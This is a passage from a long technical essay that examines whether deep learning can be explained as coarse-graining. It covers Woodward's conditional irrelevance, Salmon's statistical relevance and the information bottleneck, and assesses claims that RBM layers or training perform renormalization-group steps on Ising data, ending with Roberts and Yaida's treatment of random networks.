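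| (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.6, bright | 0.6, bright |
| (0.3, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.6, bright | 0.42, not bright |
| (0.1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.475 | 0.475, not bright | 0.325, not bright |

The outcome $E$ is the label and $U$ is the mean. The top and bottom rows differ by one pixel, and both classifiers label them differently, so the pixels matter to both. The mean also matters to both. The middle row tests condition 3 because it has the same mean as the top row but different pixels. A gives these two rows the same label, as it would any image with that mean, because it uses only the mean. B labels them differently. Given the mean, pixel detail is therefore conditionally irrelevant for A but not for B.

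B does meet some of the weaker conditions. It always labels an image "bright" if the mean is above about 0.77 and never does if the mean is below about 0.23, so pixel detail can affect the label only between those values. The share of the variance in B's score that the mean accounts for depends on the images. If the four pixels vary independently and by equal amounts, the share is 58 per cent. But neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, and if every pair of pixels has a correlation of 0.95, the share is 99 per cent. B then looks almost exactly like A on typical images, but changing two pixels without changing the mean can still reverse B's label.

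### Does this capture what the renormalization group does?

In *BATTER (MAN)ING FUNDAMENTALISM* (2023), his comments on a book by Batterman, Woodward himself asks whether conditional irrelevance captures "at least part of what is going on" in renormalization, and he invites Batterman and others to answer.

It fits fairly well if $E$ is a critical exponent such as $\beta$. The detailed variables then describe the microscopic interactions of a magnet, and $U$ is the magnet's dimension and the symmetry of its spins. Interactions that alter the symmetry change $\beta$, while a weak next-nearest-neighbour interaction that preserves it shifts only the critical temperature. This agrees with Woodward's point that irrelevance is relative to an outcome.

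Still, Woodward's definition is incomplete, partly because, as he says, it gives no method for finding the coarse variables or for telling which variables are irrelevant. The renormalization group does this for certain problems, and he leaves open whether other methods could do the same for other problems.

The definition also doesn't explain why the relation holds. Someone could establish all three conditions for a gas by experiment without knowing why the arrangement of the molecules doesn't matter. Woodward treats this as a further question, and Batterman's book is about how systems that differ at a small scale can behave alike at a large one. For magnets, the answer is that the irrelevant couplings decay.

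### Which coarse variables?

The lack of a method matters because the choice of variables can make the definition very easy to satisfy. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) illustrates this with a pigeon that pecks at anything red. When the pigeon pecks at a scarlet target, most people would say that it pecked because the target was red, and that "because it was scarlet" is too specific. Woodward had proposed a rule called *proportionality* to support this judgement. Roughly, it requires different values of the cause to go with different values of the effect, with no unused distinctions.

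Franklin-Hall replies that the rule doesn't favour red. A variable with just two values, scarlet and cyan, also satisfies it, because scarlet goes with pecking and cyan with not pecking.

We could also require the values of the cause to cover every way the effect might occur or fail to occur. This favours red over scarlet, but it favours a list of unrelated causes over both. The pigeon would also peck if someone gave it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum, so the best cause would be "a red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation". Preferring causes that work under a wide range of background conditions doesn't help. Red targets work only in the light, but we can add "and the light is on" to that entry and do the same for the others. The resulting variable satisfies all the rules but means little more than "circumstances in which this pigeon pecks". Franklin-Hall attributes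 this problem to interventionists accepting anything with at least two values as a variable.

She is criticising Woodward's way of ranking explanations, not conditional irrelevance, but the same difficulty arises here. Classifier B failed condition 3 when $U$ was the mean. If $U$ is instead B's own score, the pixels and the score both affect the label, but once the score is fixed, no further change to the pixels can alter the label. Pixel detail is therefore conditionally irrelevant for B, given its score. The same is true of the network that memorised random labels, whose ten output scores can replace all 3,072 input numbers, and of any other classifier that computes its label from a few scores. So the existence of a small set of variables that makes the pixels conditionally irrelevant does not help explain why a network generalises.

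Woodward's most direct possible reply is that he claims less than Franklin-Hall's targets do. He holds that conditional irrelevance makes it permissible to use coarse variables, because nothing of explanatory value is lost, but he doesn't claim that the coarse explanation is better. His definition can therefore allow several sets of variables to meet the condition. This reply doesn't help the coarse-graining explanation of deep learning, which needs the network to respond to particular coarse features, such as the outline of a cat.

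He also requires cause and effect to be suitably distinct. This rules out using the label as the coarse variable, but it is less clear that it rules out the score. In a footnote he considers also requiring a coarse variable to have a certain coherence, so that a coarse procedure can change it, as when placing a gas in a heat bath affects all its molecules in a coordinated way. He says he doesn't know how to state this condition precisely, and it doesn't obviously help here, because turning down the light dims all four pixels together and lowers both the mean and B's score.

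A more practical remedy is to choose the coarse variables before looking at how the classifier uses them. Physicists do this when they fix a blocking rule and then calculate which couplings grow. If we choose the mean as the coarse variable in advance, A passes and B fails, and either result could have been different.

### The statistical version

Conditional irrelevance concerns what would happen under interventions. There is an older statistical counterpart, which the philosopher Wesley Salmon developed around 1970. A factor $C$ is statistically relevant to an outcome $B$ within a population $A$ if

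$$P(B \mid A, C) \neq P(B \mid A)$$

In a well-known example, a man takes contraceptive pills and doesn't become pregnant. The pills make no difference to the probability of pregnancy among men, so they don't explain why he didn't become pregnant. Salmon proposed explaining an outcome by dividing the population into groups with different probabilities of that outcome, so that no further factor changes the probability within any group.

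Räz applies this to neural networks in *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance* (2022). He proves that Salmon's divisions are equivalent to what statisticians call a *minimal sufficient statistic*. A summary $T(X)$ of an input $X$ is sufficient for a label $Y$ if $P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid T(X))$, which means that the full input gives no more information about the label than the summary does. It is minimal if it is the coarsest sufficient summary.

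Suppose each of the four pixels is either black or white, and all 16 images are equally likely. People say whether each image is bright, and the probability of a "yes" depends only on the number of white pixels. For zero to four white pixels, it is 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95 per cent. The number of white pixels is then the minimal sufficient statistic. It sorts the 16 images into five groups and has 2.03 bits of information, compared with 4 for the full image.

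An exactly sufficient summary may have to keep many distinctions that hardly matter. The *information bottleneck*, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999, relaxes the requirement. It looks for a summary $T$ that minimises

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

Here $I(X;T)$ is the information that the summary keeps about the input, $I(T;Y)$ is the information it gives about the label, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the critical exponent) sets the weight given to the label information. If we merge "zero" with "one" and "three" with "four" in the example, the summary keeps 1.58 bits about the image, while its information about the label falls only from 0.228 to 0.214 bits. The coarser summary is the better of the two whenever $\beta$ is below about 32. Räz uses the bottleneck to connect Salmon's model to deep networks, on the hypothesis that training implicitly solves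 a problem of this kind.

Researchers dispute whether trained networks compress their inputs in this way. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in 2017 that networks do. They trained small networks on inputs of 12 binary digits and estimated the information in each layer by sorting its activations into 30 bins. Information about the label rose quickly at first, then information about the input fell over a much longer period. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby credited this second phase with the networks' good generalisation.

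Saxe and colleagues challenged this account in 2018. The original networks used an activation function that flattens out at both ends, so large activations crowd into the outermost bins. When they used the more common function that turns negative values into zero, the compression phase generally disappeared, and they found no clear link between compression and generalisation. In 2019, Goldfeld and colleagues showed that distinct inputs almost always produce distinct activations if a network has no noise and its activation function never gives two different inputs the same output. The activations of such a network therefore keep all 12 bits of information about a 12-digit input throughout training. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the binned estimates had measured the clustering of activations from similar inputs. The apparent loss of detail thus depended on the 30 bins, a coarse-graining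 that the experimenters had chosen.

One of Saxe and colleagues' results is more favourable to the coarse-graining idea. They built inputs in which one part was relevant to the task and another wasn't, and the hidden layers lost information about the irrelevant part even when their total information about the input grew. This is close to what a coarse-graining explanation needs. But the experimenters knew which part was irrelevant because they had designed it that way, and nobody can be sure which details of a photograph are irrelevant.

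The problem of variables also affects the minimal sufficient statistic. If the image completely determines the label, the coarsest sufficient summary of the image is the label itself. For a photograph of a cat, that summary is the word "cat", which is correct but doesn't explain how anyone could get the word from the photograph.

### What a claim of irrelevance owes

The statistical and interventionist versions can give different results for the same classifier. If the first two pixels are equal in every image of a collection, B's extra term is always zero. Within that collection, pixel detail is statistically irrelevant to B's label, given the mean. B gets the same test score as A, and replacing every image with its mean brightness would not reduce accuracy. Yet B would still respond to a difference between those two pixels in an image outside the collection.

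The pixel detail makes no difference to A because its formula gives all four pixels the same weight, so a change that preserves their sum preserves the score on any image. For B, the reason would have to be a fact about the images, such as their first two pixels always being nearly equal, and it would cover only images with that property. Batterman and Woodward look for facts of this second kind in the statistics of photographs. Either kind of reason can support an explanation, but the two support different predictions about new images. A good test score is equally consistent with both, and it could also result from a lucky choice of test images. So anyone who calls some features of an input irrelevant, based on a theory or on an attribution map that scores each feature's contribution, must explain why those features make no difference, beyond observing that the network does well without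 them.

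## Do the layers of a neural network carry out renormalization steps?

If the layers of a trained network carried out renormalization steps, the physicists' calculation of which details drop out might also apply to deep learning. That would support the coarse-graining explanation in a way that averaging blocks of pixels can't.

Several physicists have argued that the layers do work like this, at least in one kind of network. They mostly test the idea on configurations of the Ising model, because there they already know what a good coarse description looks like. (Physicists also apply renormalization to ensembles of networks with random weights, which is a separate project.)

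### Layers built as scales

An early version of the comparison comes from Bény (2013), in *Deep learning and the renormalization group*. He took a numerical method from quantum physics, the multiscale entanglement renormalization ansatz (MERA), and turned it into a design for a learning algorithm. The design runs renormalization backwards. It starts from a few coarse variables and adds detail one scale at a time, so that the probability distribution $\mu$ over complete images is

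$$\mu = \pi_1 \circ \pi_2 \circ \dots \circ \pi_{j_{\max}}(e)$$

Here $e$ is a fixed distribution on the coarsest lattice, and each $\pi_j$ is a random rule that replaces every site with a 2 by 2 block of finer sites. A site can influence only its own block and nearby blocks, so each layer can create correlations at only one scale. Five layers turn a single site into the 1,024 pixels of a 32 by 32 image.

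The layers of this network correspond to scales only because Bény designed them that way, and he reports no experiments. His training method that needs the least computation assumes that the energy function of the data is *local*, a sum of terms that each involve a few neighbouring sites. He concedes that photographs probably don't meet this assumption, because their long-range structure doesn't follow from correlations between nearby pixels. For such data he only outlines a method that trains one scale after another, and he says the difficulties lie in coarse-graining the training data.

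### Restricted Boltzmann machines

The best-known claim concerns networks that nobody designed with renormalization in mind. A *restricted Boltzmann machine* (RBM) has two layers of units, each with the value +1 or −1. The visible units $v_i$ hold the data, such as the pixels of a black-and-white image or the spins of a magnet, and the hidden units $h_j$ describe the data in other terms. Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, write the energy of the two layers together as

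$$E(v,h) = \sum_j b_j h_j + \sum_{i,j} v_i w_{ij} h_j + \sum_i c_i v_i$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ and the biases $b_j$ and $c_i$ are adjustable. The probability of a joint configuration is

$$p(v,h) = \frac{e^{-E(v,h)}}{\mathcal{Z}}$$

where $\mathcal{Z}$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Summing over the hidden units gives the RBM's own distribution $p(v)$ over the data. Training tries to bring this close to the true distribution $P(v)$ by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence

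$$D = \sum_v P(v) \ln\frac{P(v)}{p(v)}$$

which is zero only if the two distributions are equal. No labels enter the calculation, so this is *unsupervised* learning. To make a deep network, one trains a single RBM, treats the values of its hidden units as a new data set, trains another RBM on that, and so on.

The energy has no term linking two visible units, so the visible units are independent of each other once the hidden units are fixed. Any correlation between two pixels must come from hidden units that influence both.

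### Mehta and Schwab's mapping

We can write any distribution that gives every configuration a nonzero probability as $P(v) = e^{-H(v)}/Z$ by setting $H(v) = -\ln P(v)$ up to a constant. For the Ising model, $H$ is a sum over neighbouring pairs, $-K\sum s_is_j$.

Leo Kadanoff's *variational* method of renormalization introduces coarse spins $h$ and a function $T(v,h)$ that couples them to the fine spins $v$. Summing over the fine spins gives an energy function $H'$ for the coarse ones:

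$$e^{-H'(h)} = \sum_v e^{T(v,h) - H(v)}$$

The step is exact, in Mehta and Schwab's sense, if

$$\sum_h e^{T(v,h)} = 1 \quad \text{for every } v$$

This is the *trace condition*. In most models nobody can satisfy it with a usable $T$, so Kadanoff's method gives $T$ some adjustable parameters and chooses them to make the free energies of the fine and coarse systems as nearly equal as possible. (The free energy here is $-\ln Z$.)

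To connect this with the RBM, Mehta and Schwab set

$$T(v,h) = -E(v,h) + H(v)$$

If we put this into the equation for $H'$, the two copies of $H(v)$ cancel and leave

$$e^{-H'(h)} = \sum_v e^{-E(v,h)} = \mathcal{Z}\,p(h)$$

So the energy function that renormalization assigns to the coarse spins is the one that the RBM assigns to its hidden units. The trace condition becomes

$$\sum_h e^{-E(v,h)} = e^{-H(v)} \quad \text{for every } v$$

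The left side is $\mathcal{Z}\,p(v)$ and the right side is $Z\,P(v)$. Both distributions sum to 1, so the condition implies $p(v) = P(v)$. Conversely, if $p(v) = P(v)$, the condition holds for a suitable choice of the free constant in $H$. An RBM that fits its data perfectly is therefore an exact renormalization step in this sense. Mehta and Schwab conclude that there is a one-to-one mapping between variational renormalization and deep networks made of RBMs, and that deep learning "may be implementing a generalized RG-like scheme" to find the important features of data.

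### What the mapping leaves open

The algebra is correct, but it supports a much weaker conclusion about coarse-graining than the one drawn. When the fit is perfect, $e^{T(v,h)}$ equals $p(v,h)/p(v)$, which is the conditional probability $p(h \mid v)$. The trace condition then means that the probabilities of the possible hidden configurations, given the visible one, add up to 1.

Any rule for choosing coarse spins satisfies this condition, including majority vote in each block, keeping every second spin, and tossing a coin for each block without looking at its spins. Physicists need the condition because it preserves the total $Z$, but they must choose among the rules on other grounds, such as whether the coarse model has short-range couplings and yields the right critical exponents.

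A perfect fit does rule out the coin tosses, at least for correlated data, because an RBM can produce correlations only through its hidden units. But it doesn't require the hidden units to represent anything large. Take two neighbouring spins, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and one hidden unit connected to both with weight $w$. Summing over the hidden unit gives

$$\sum_{h=\pm1} e^{wh(s_1+s_2)} = 2\cosh\big(w(s_1+s_2)\big)$$

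This is the same sum as in the decimation of the one-dimensional chain, where removing a middle spin left a direct coupling between its neighbours. Here we use it in reverse, adding a middle spin to create a coupling we want. This gives an Ising coupling $K$ between $s_1$ and $s_2$ if $\cosh 2w = e^{2K}$.

A 40 by 40 lattice whose opposite edges are joined has 1,600 spins and 3,200 neighbouring pairs. An RBM with one hidden unit for each pair and $w \approx 0.73$ reproduces the Ising distribution at $K = 0.408$ exactly. It satisfies the trace condition, so by Mehta and Schwab's definition it is an exact renormalization step. Yet it hasn't coarse-grained anything, because its hidden layer is twice as large as its visible layer and each hidden unit responds to only two adjacent spins.

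Mehta and Schwab require fewer hidden units than visible ones when they define the coarse spins, although they mention that larger hidden layers are common in practice. But an RBM with a small hidden layer generally can't fit the data perfectly, and then the equation $T = -E + H$ doesn't determine which information the hidden units keep. Training keeps whatever most reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of complete configurations and has no built-in preference for large scales. Mehta and Schwab point out that variational renormalization approximates differently, by reducing a difference in free energy. The mapping is therefore exact only in the case where it holds by definition.

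They also note that the correspondence doesn't depend on the form of $E$, so it holds for any Boltzmann machine, including ones with connections inside a layer. This generality gives reason to doubt that the mapping explains anything about particular networks. Similarly, *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng, 2019) argues that the mapping shows only that some aspects of RBM learning are consistent with the structure of renormalization. It gives examples that satisfy Mehta and Schwab's equations but perform no renormalization flow.

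### Who decides which features matter?

*Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2017) contains the sharpest published criticism, though its main argument is that simple physical laws make natural data easy to learn. The dispute began with an earlier draft by Lin and Tegmark. Physicists often call a renormalization step exact if it preserves the total $Z$, and Mehta and Schwab had written that the free energies are equal if and only if the trace condition holds. Lin and Tegmark showed that the total can stay the same while the distribution of the fine variables changes.

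Their construction works even when the fine variable is a single fair coin, with weight 1 for heads and 1 for tails, so that $Z = 2$. Coupling it to a second fair coin can give the four joint outcomes weights ¾, ¾, ¼ and ¼, with the larger weights on the two outcomes where the original coin lands heads. The total is still 2, but the original coin now lands heads three times in four.

Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, replied that they agreed and had never claimed otherwise. They said their "if and only if" was a typographical error and that they rely on the stronger trace condition. Equal free energies require $\sum_h e^{T(v,h)}$ to equal 1 on average over the data, whereas the trace condition requires it to equal 1 for each $v$. For the coin, the sum is 1.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails, so the average is 1 but the trace condition fails.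 The example therefore doesn't refute the mapping.

That settles the technical point in Schwab and Mehta's favour. In the published version, Lin and colleagues answer that the trace condition is still far too weak to define renormalization. Any two systems that don't interact satisfy it, so one could call a cat a renormalized dog if the two didn't interact. They also find it confusing to call the method variational renormalization, because Kadanoff's method minimises the mismatch in free energy, not the violation of the trace condition.

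Lin and colleagues' larger objection is that renormalization makes sense only after someone has specified which features are of interest. In statistical physics these are usually macroscopic quantities, such as the magnetization or the specific heat. An unsupervised RBM receives raw configurations, with nothing to mark which features are signal and which are noise. Lin and colleagues therefore class renormalization with *supervised* learning, in which labels determine what the network should extract. Schwab and Mehta say they will not comment on Lin and colleagues' other claims about renormalization and neural networks.

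Lin and colleagues illustrate the link between features and couplings with random textures. The energy of a texture $x$ is

$$H = \sum_{i \ge 0} y_i \int (\nabla^i x)^2\, d^2r$$

Here $\nabla^i$ means differentiating $i$ times, so terms with a higher $i$ respond more strongly to fine detail. Different classes of image have different values of the parameters $y_i$. Averaging over blocks of $b$ by $b$ pixels and rescaling changes these to

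$$y_i' = b^{\,2-2i}\,y_i$$

With $b = 2$, each step multiplies $y_0$ by 4, leaves $y_1$ unchanged and divides $y_2$ by 4. If two classes differ in $y_0$, a classifier can coarse-grain repeatedly without losing the difference. But if they differ only in $y_2$, five steps shrink the difference by a factor of 1,024, so a network that renormalized its input would discard the information it needed to tell the classes apart. The coupling $y_2$ is irrelevant in the technical sense whatever the labels are, but whether it matters to the classifier depends on them.

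This seems right, and it applies to more than RBMs. Still, calling renormalization supervised learning goes a little too far. A physicist studying a magnet's large-scale behaviour doesn't label each configuration. The blocking rule supplies the preference for large scales, and a network's architecture can supply a similar one. Lin and colleagues themselves accept that MERA, an unsupervised method, yields a renormalization flow because of its special structure. An image classifier has both labels and filters that combine neighbouring pixels, so it could in principle have the preference that an RBM lacks, but its labels may favour fine texture as easily as large outlines.

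### What trained RBMs do with Ising configurations

An RBM might still learn something like renormalization from suitable data, even if the mapping doesn't require it to. Mehta and Schwab looked at two examples.

For the one-dimensional chain, Mehta and Schwab built a network by hand, setting the weights in successive layers equal to the couplings $K$, $K'$, $K''$ and so on that decimation produces. Each layer then carries out one decimation. They did not train the network, and they acknowledge that the hidden layers contain no information about half of the visible spins.

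For their two-dimensional example, Mehta and Schwab did train a network, a stack of RBMs with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units. They trained it on configurations of a 40 by 40 Ising model at $K = 0.408$, about 8 per cent above the critical temperature. (The paper's main text gives 20,000 configurations and its appendix 40,000.) A penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushed many of them to zero. Mehta and Schwab then multiplied the weight matrices of successive layers to find which visible spins each hidden unit depends on.

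Each hidden unit depended on a compact patch of neighbouring spins. The patches were about the same size within a layer and grew from one layer to the next. The 25 units in the top layer were enough to reconstruct the broad pattern of a configuration, which is a 64-fold compression. The network learned these patches even though its layout did not specify which spins were neighbours, and the result does resemble Kadanoff's blocks.

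The patches have a simpler explanation, though. Mehta and Schwab set the penalty strong enough to keep the units from all connecting to one another. A hidden unit that can use only a few spins models the data best when those spins vary together, and in an Ising model those are neighbours. Patches should also form with any other data in which nearby values are similar, even if the data don't come from a system with a critical point. This would be a kind of coarse-graining, but a renormalization step must also rescale lengths and determine the couplings of the coarse model.

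The rest of the step can be checked by measuring the correlation length in each layer. The correlation length at $K = 0.408$ is about 7.5 lattice spacings by Onsager's exact solution. Each layer has a quarter as many units as the one below, which corresponds to $b = 2$, so the correlation length should fall to about 3.7, 1.9 and 0.9 spacings in the three hidden layers, and so the top 25 units should be only weakly correlated with each other. Mehta and Schwab's evidence consists of patches and reconstructions, which don't test this prediction.

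*A Deep Dive into the Connections Between the Renormalization Group* (2023) re-examined stacks of RBMs trained on the two-dimensional Ising model. Their block structure again looked like renormalization, but the weights between the layers were not quantitatively consistent with a renormalization of the spins.

De Mello Koch and colleagues compared one RBM layer with one renormalization step, using networks with 100 to 1,024 visible units and 81 to 256 hidden units. They mainly used correlation functions, which measure how the values at two or more points vary together. In block-spin renormalization, a coarse spin correlates most strongly with the fine spins in its own block, so correlations between hidden and visible units can show whether a layer forms blocks. The trained RBMs did show such patterns. They also examined the patterns that a trained RBM generates, which agreed with those from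 renormalization on the largest scales but differed in important ways on short scales. The temperature also changed differently.

Agreement on the largest scales gives some support to the loose idea that RBMs coarse-grain, but it doesn't establish that a layer computes a renormalization step. Such a step determines the whole distribution of the coarse spins, including the correlations between nearest neighbours.

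### A flow in the wrong direction

Iso, Shiba and Yokoo (2018) found a more striking mismatch in *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow*, when they tested whether an RBM changes a magnet's apparent temperature in the same way as renormalization. Under renormalization, a magnet slightly above its critical temperature $T_c$ looks hotter at each step, and one slightly below looks colder, because the deviation from $T_c$ is a relevant coupling.

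They generated 1,000 configurations of a 10 by 10 Ising model at each of 25 temperatures, from 0 to 6 in steps of 0.25, in units where $T_c$ is 2.27. They trained RBMs on all 25,000 configurations without temperature labels. A trained RBM can *reconstruct* a configuration by choosing values for its hidden units given the visible ones, and then new values for the visible units given the hidden ones. They repeated this for up to 1,000 steps, producing a sequence of configurations.

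They trained a separate network on labelled configurations to estimate the temperature of the reconstructions. A lattice of 100 spins is too small to give a precise estimate, so they compared the distributions of estimates over many configurations. The table gives the main results.

| Training temperatures | Hidden units | Start | What happened to the reconstructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 6 | 64 | 0 | Reached $T_c$ within several steps and stayed there |
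| 0 to 6 | 64 | 6 | Reached $T_c$ after about 50 steps and stayed there |
| 0 to 6 | 225 | 0 | Near $T_c$ after 10 steps, then moved to high temperature |
| 4 to 6 | 64 or 225 | 0 | Passed $T_c$ and moved to high temperature |
| 0 only | 64 or 225 | 6 | Passed $T_c$ and moved to low temperature |

With up to 100 hidden units, the sequences from RBMs trained on the full range moved towards the critical temperature from both sides, which is the opposite of renormalization. This happened even when Iso and colleagues left out the two training temperatures closest to $T_c$. They conjecture that critical configurations, which contain aligned patches of every size, combine the features of all the temperatures in the training set. They suspect that RBMs with more than 100 hidden units also learn the noise in the hot configurations, which would explain why those sequences end at high temperature.

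This counts against Mehta and Schwab less than it might seem, because the successive reconstructions aren't successive layers. Each reconstruction has 100 spins, like the configuration before it, so the procedure neither reduces the number of variables nor rescales anything.

It is also a standard way of drawing samples from an RBM. If it runs long enough, the configurations follow the RBM's own distribution $p(v)$, wherever they started. This accounts for the last two rows of the table, where the sequences drifted towards the temperatures in the training data. An RBM that had fitted all 25 temperatures perfectly would therefore eventually have produced configurations from the whole range, so a stable peak at $T_c$ suggests an imperfect fit that favours critical-looking patterns. These patterns may resemble a critical magnet only roughly, since de Mello Koch and colleagues found differences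 at short scales. We can learn something from the experiment about what RBMs learn from a mixture of temperatures, but very little about whether layers renormalize.

### The claimed proof for the chain

*Interpreting Deep Learning by Establishing a Rigorous Corresponding Relationship with Renormalization Group* makes the strongest claim of equivalence, in a theorem about ordinary fully connected networks whose inputs are configurations of the one-dimensional Ising chain. According to the theorem, training drives a coupling $J_t$, defined from the network's $M$ outputs at training time $t$, to zero. The chain's own coupling also approaches a fixed point at zero under decimation, and the paper concludes that training is equivalent to renormalization.

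The proof assumes that the optimal value of every weight and bias is zero. The activation function is $f(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, so training would produce a network that outputs $f(0) = ½$ for every input. This network couldn't classify anything and would retain none of the chain's features, large or small.

The limit of $J_t$ also depends on a free choice. The paper defines $J_t$ through an equation that keeps the total $Z$ of an $N$-spin chain constant during training, and this equation contains an arbitrary smooth function $g(t)$ with $g(0) = 0$. Once all outputs equal ½, the equation reduces to

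$$Z = e^{N g(\infty)}\, 2^N\, e^{J_\infty M/4}$$

and so

$$J_\infty = \frac{4}{M}\big(\ln Z - N\ln 2 - N g(\infty)\big)$$

The agreement with the fixed point comes from the choice of $g$. The proof uses a $g$ that makes the bracket vanish, so $J_\infty$ is zero. With $g = 0$ throughout, a long chain with coupling 1 and half as many outputs as inputs gives $J_\infty \approx 3.5$.

Besides, $t$ measures training time, whereas the analogy is about what happens from layer to layer in a trained network. The same argument works for a network with no hidden layers. So the theorem, though it may be correct as stated, does not support the idea that depth corresponds to scale.

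### Training networks to find good coarse variables

Physicists have had more success in the opposite direction, using networks as tools for renormalization. Maciej Koch-Janusz and Zohar Ringel train a network to choose the coarse variable for a block of spins so that it has as much *mutual information* as possible with spins some distance from the block. Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable gives about another.

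In the one-dimensional chain with $K = 1$ and no magnetic field, for example, suppose we may keep one bit about a pair of neighbouring spins. We could keep the direction of one of them, or whether the two agree. The direction of a spin gives about 0.08 bits of information about the direction of a spin four places away. Whether the two agree gives no information about it, because reversing every spin in the chain reverses the distant spin but leaves the agreement unchanged. By this criterion we therefore keep the direction, as we do in decimation.

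By requiring the other spins to be some distance away, the physicists build in the preference for large scales. They explicitly make the choice of features that Lin and colleagues found missing from the unsupervised RBM.

More recently, Zhao, Fogler and You (2025), in *Application of deep neural networks for computing the renormalization group flow*, trained an invertible network on a different criterion, a principle of *minimal* mutual information. Because the network is invertible, it rearranges the details of a configuration without destroying any. For a simple one-dimensional model with a smooth field, it learned the known decimation rule. For the two-dimensional $\phi^4$ model, it located a critical point of the expected kind and estimated the correlation-length exponent $\nu$.

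These models also help us decide when to trust a learned variable, because we can check the result of a network trained on them against a known rule or exponent. Photographs of cats have no such reference value, and a good test score isn't enough to determine whether the network's learned summary relies on outlines or on textures that happen to go with the labels.

A network that finds a good coarse-graining for a magnet shows that suitable weights exist and that training can reach them when the objective rewards information about distant spins, or something similar. This does not show that ordinary classifiers renormalize. An image classifier's objective rewards correct labels and has no term for distance or scale, and Zhang and colleagues' networks could satisfy it by memorizing random labels.

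## Can the renormalization group be applied to the theory of a network instead?

The physicists in the previous section mostly compared a network's layers with renormalization steps applied to its input. Others instead renormalize a probability distribution over networks. This is closer to how physicists study magnets, because they can define couplings and calculate which ones grow. But their calculations mostly remove details of the network, while the coarse-graining explanation requires details of the input photograph to drop out.

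### A distribution over networks

Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same images usually end at different functions $f(x;\theta)$. We can treat the possible networks as an ensemble, as statistical physics treats the possible configurations of a magnet. A single network is then one configuration, and the couplings are parameters of the distribution, such as the variance of the initial weights.

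| | Magnet | Layers as renormalization steps | Distribution over networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One configuration | A pattern of spins | An image | A network, or the function it computes |
| The ensemble | All patterns, with their probabilities | All images, with their probabilities | All networks that random weights and training can produce |
| What a step sums out | Fine spins | Fine detail of the image | Earlier layers, or parts of the function |

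In the last column, the image $x$ plays the role of a position, because $f$ has a value at every possible image just as a field in physics has a value at every point of space. Changing a pixel moves us to a nearby point without changing any of the couplings. So even if we know that a coupling decays, we don't yet know whether the output changes between two nearby images.

James Halverson, Anindita Maiti and Keegan Stoner worked out this correspondence with field theory in 2020. An infinitely wide random network corresponds to a field without interactions, and finite width adds interactions. Harold Erbin, Vincent Lahoche and Dine Ousmane Samary then applied renormalization equations that don't require the interactions to be weak. They found that changing the standard deviation of the random weights can be read as a renormalization flow through a space of networks. These networks are untrained,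 though. In *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, Howard, Jefferson and colleagues (2024) remark that the notion of scale and its relation to the networks people use both vary a good deal across work on random networks.

### From layer to layer

The fullest treatment of random networks comes from Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book that grew out of research with Boris Hanin. Take a fully connected network with $n$ units in each layer. Unit $i$ of layer $\ell+1$ computes the weighted sum

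$$z_i^{(\ell+1)} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}\,\sigma\big(z_j^{(\ell)}\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function, the simple nonlinear function that each unit applies to its sum. Before training, the weights $W_{ij}$ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $C/n$. We fix one image and ask how the sums in each layer vary from one random network to another. One step of the calculation is

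$$p\big(z^{(\ell+1)}\big) = \int p\big(z^{(\ell+1)} \mid z^{(\ell)}\big)\, p\big(z^{(\ell)}\big)\, dz^{(\ell)}$$

The conditional probability already averages over the weights between the two layers, and the integral sums over all the values in layer $\ell$. The parameters of the distribution then change with depth the way couplings change with scale. The number of units stays the same, and no step sums over images.

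In very wide layers the sums follow a Gaussian distribution, so the only parameter for a single image is their variance $K$. It changes from layer to layer by

$$K^{(\ell+1)} = C\;\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(z)^2\big], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0, K^{(\ell)}\big)$$

For the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative values into zero, the average is half of $K^{(\ell)}$, so each layer multiplies the variance by $C/2$. Over fifty layers, the variance shrinks to about 0.005 of its initial value if $C=1.8$ and grows by a factor of about 117 if $C=2.2$. It stays constant only if $C=2$. The distance from that critical value therefore behaves like a relevant coupling, and anyone training a deep network has to tune $C$.

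Roberts and Yaida sort activation functions into universality classes by how they behave at the critical value. ReLU belongs to a scale-invariant class, in which the variance stays at its starting value. The functions tanh and sin belong to a class whose fixed point is $K^*=0$. Both have their critical value at $C=1$, and for small $K$ a layer changes $K$ to about $K-2K^2$ for tanh and $K-K^2$ for sin. After $\ell$ layers, $K$ is roughly $1/(2\ell)$ for tanh and $1/\ell$ for sin. These have the same power of $\ell$ but different prefactors, much as magnets on two lattices share the exponent $\beta$ but have different critical temperatures. SWISH and GELU have fixed points that are stable from one side only. The sigmoid and softplus functions have no critical setting.

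At finite width, the sum over $n$ units doesn't average out completely. Let $v$ be the variance that the units of one layer, in one particular network, pass on to the sums in the next. For ReLU at $C=2$, each layer leaves the mean of $v$ unchanged and multiplies the mean of $v^2$ by $1+5/n$. After $L$ layers,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\mathbb{E}[v]^2} = \Big(1+\frac5n\Big)^L - 1$$

which is about $5L/n$ when $L/n$ is small. For ten layers of 1,000 units it is 0.05, so $v$ typically varies by about 23 per cent between random networks. For 100 layers of 100 units it is about 130, and the standard deviation of $v$ is then eleven times its mean.

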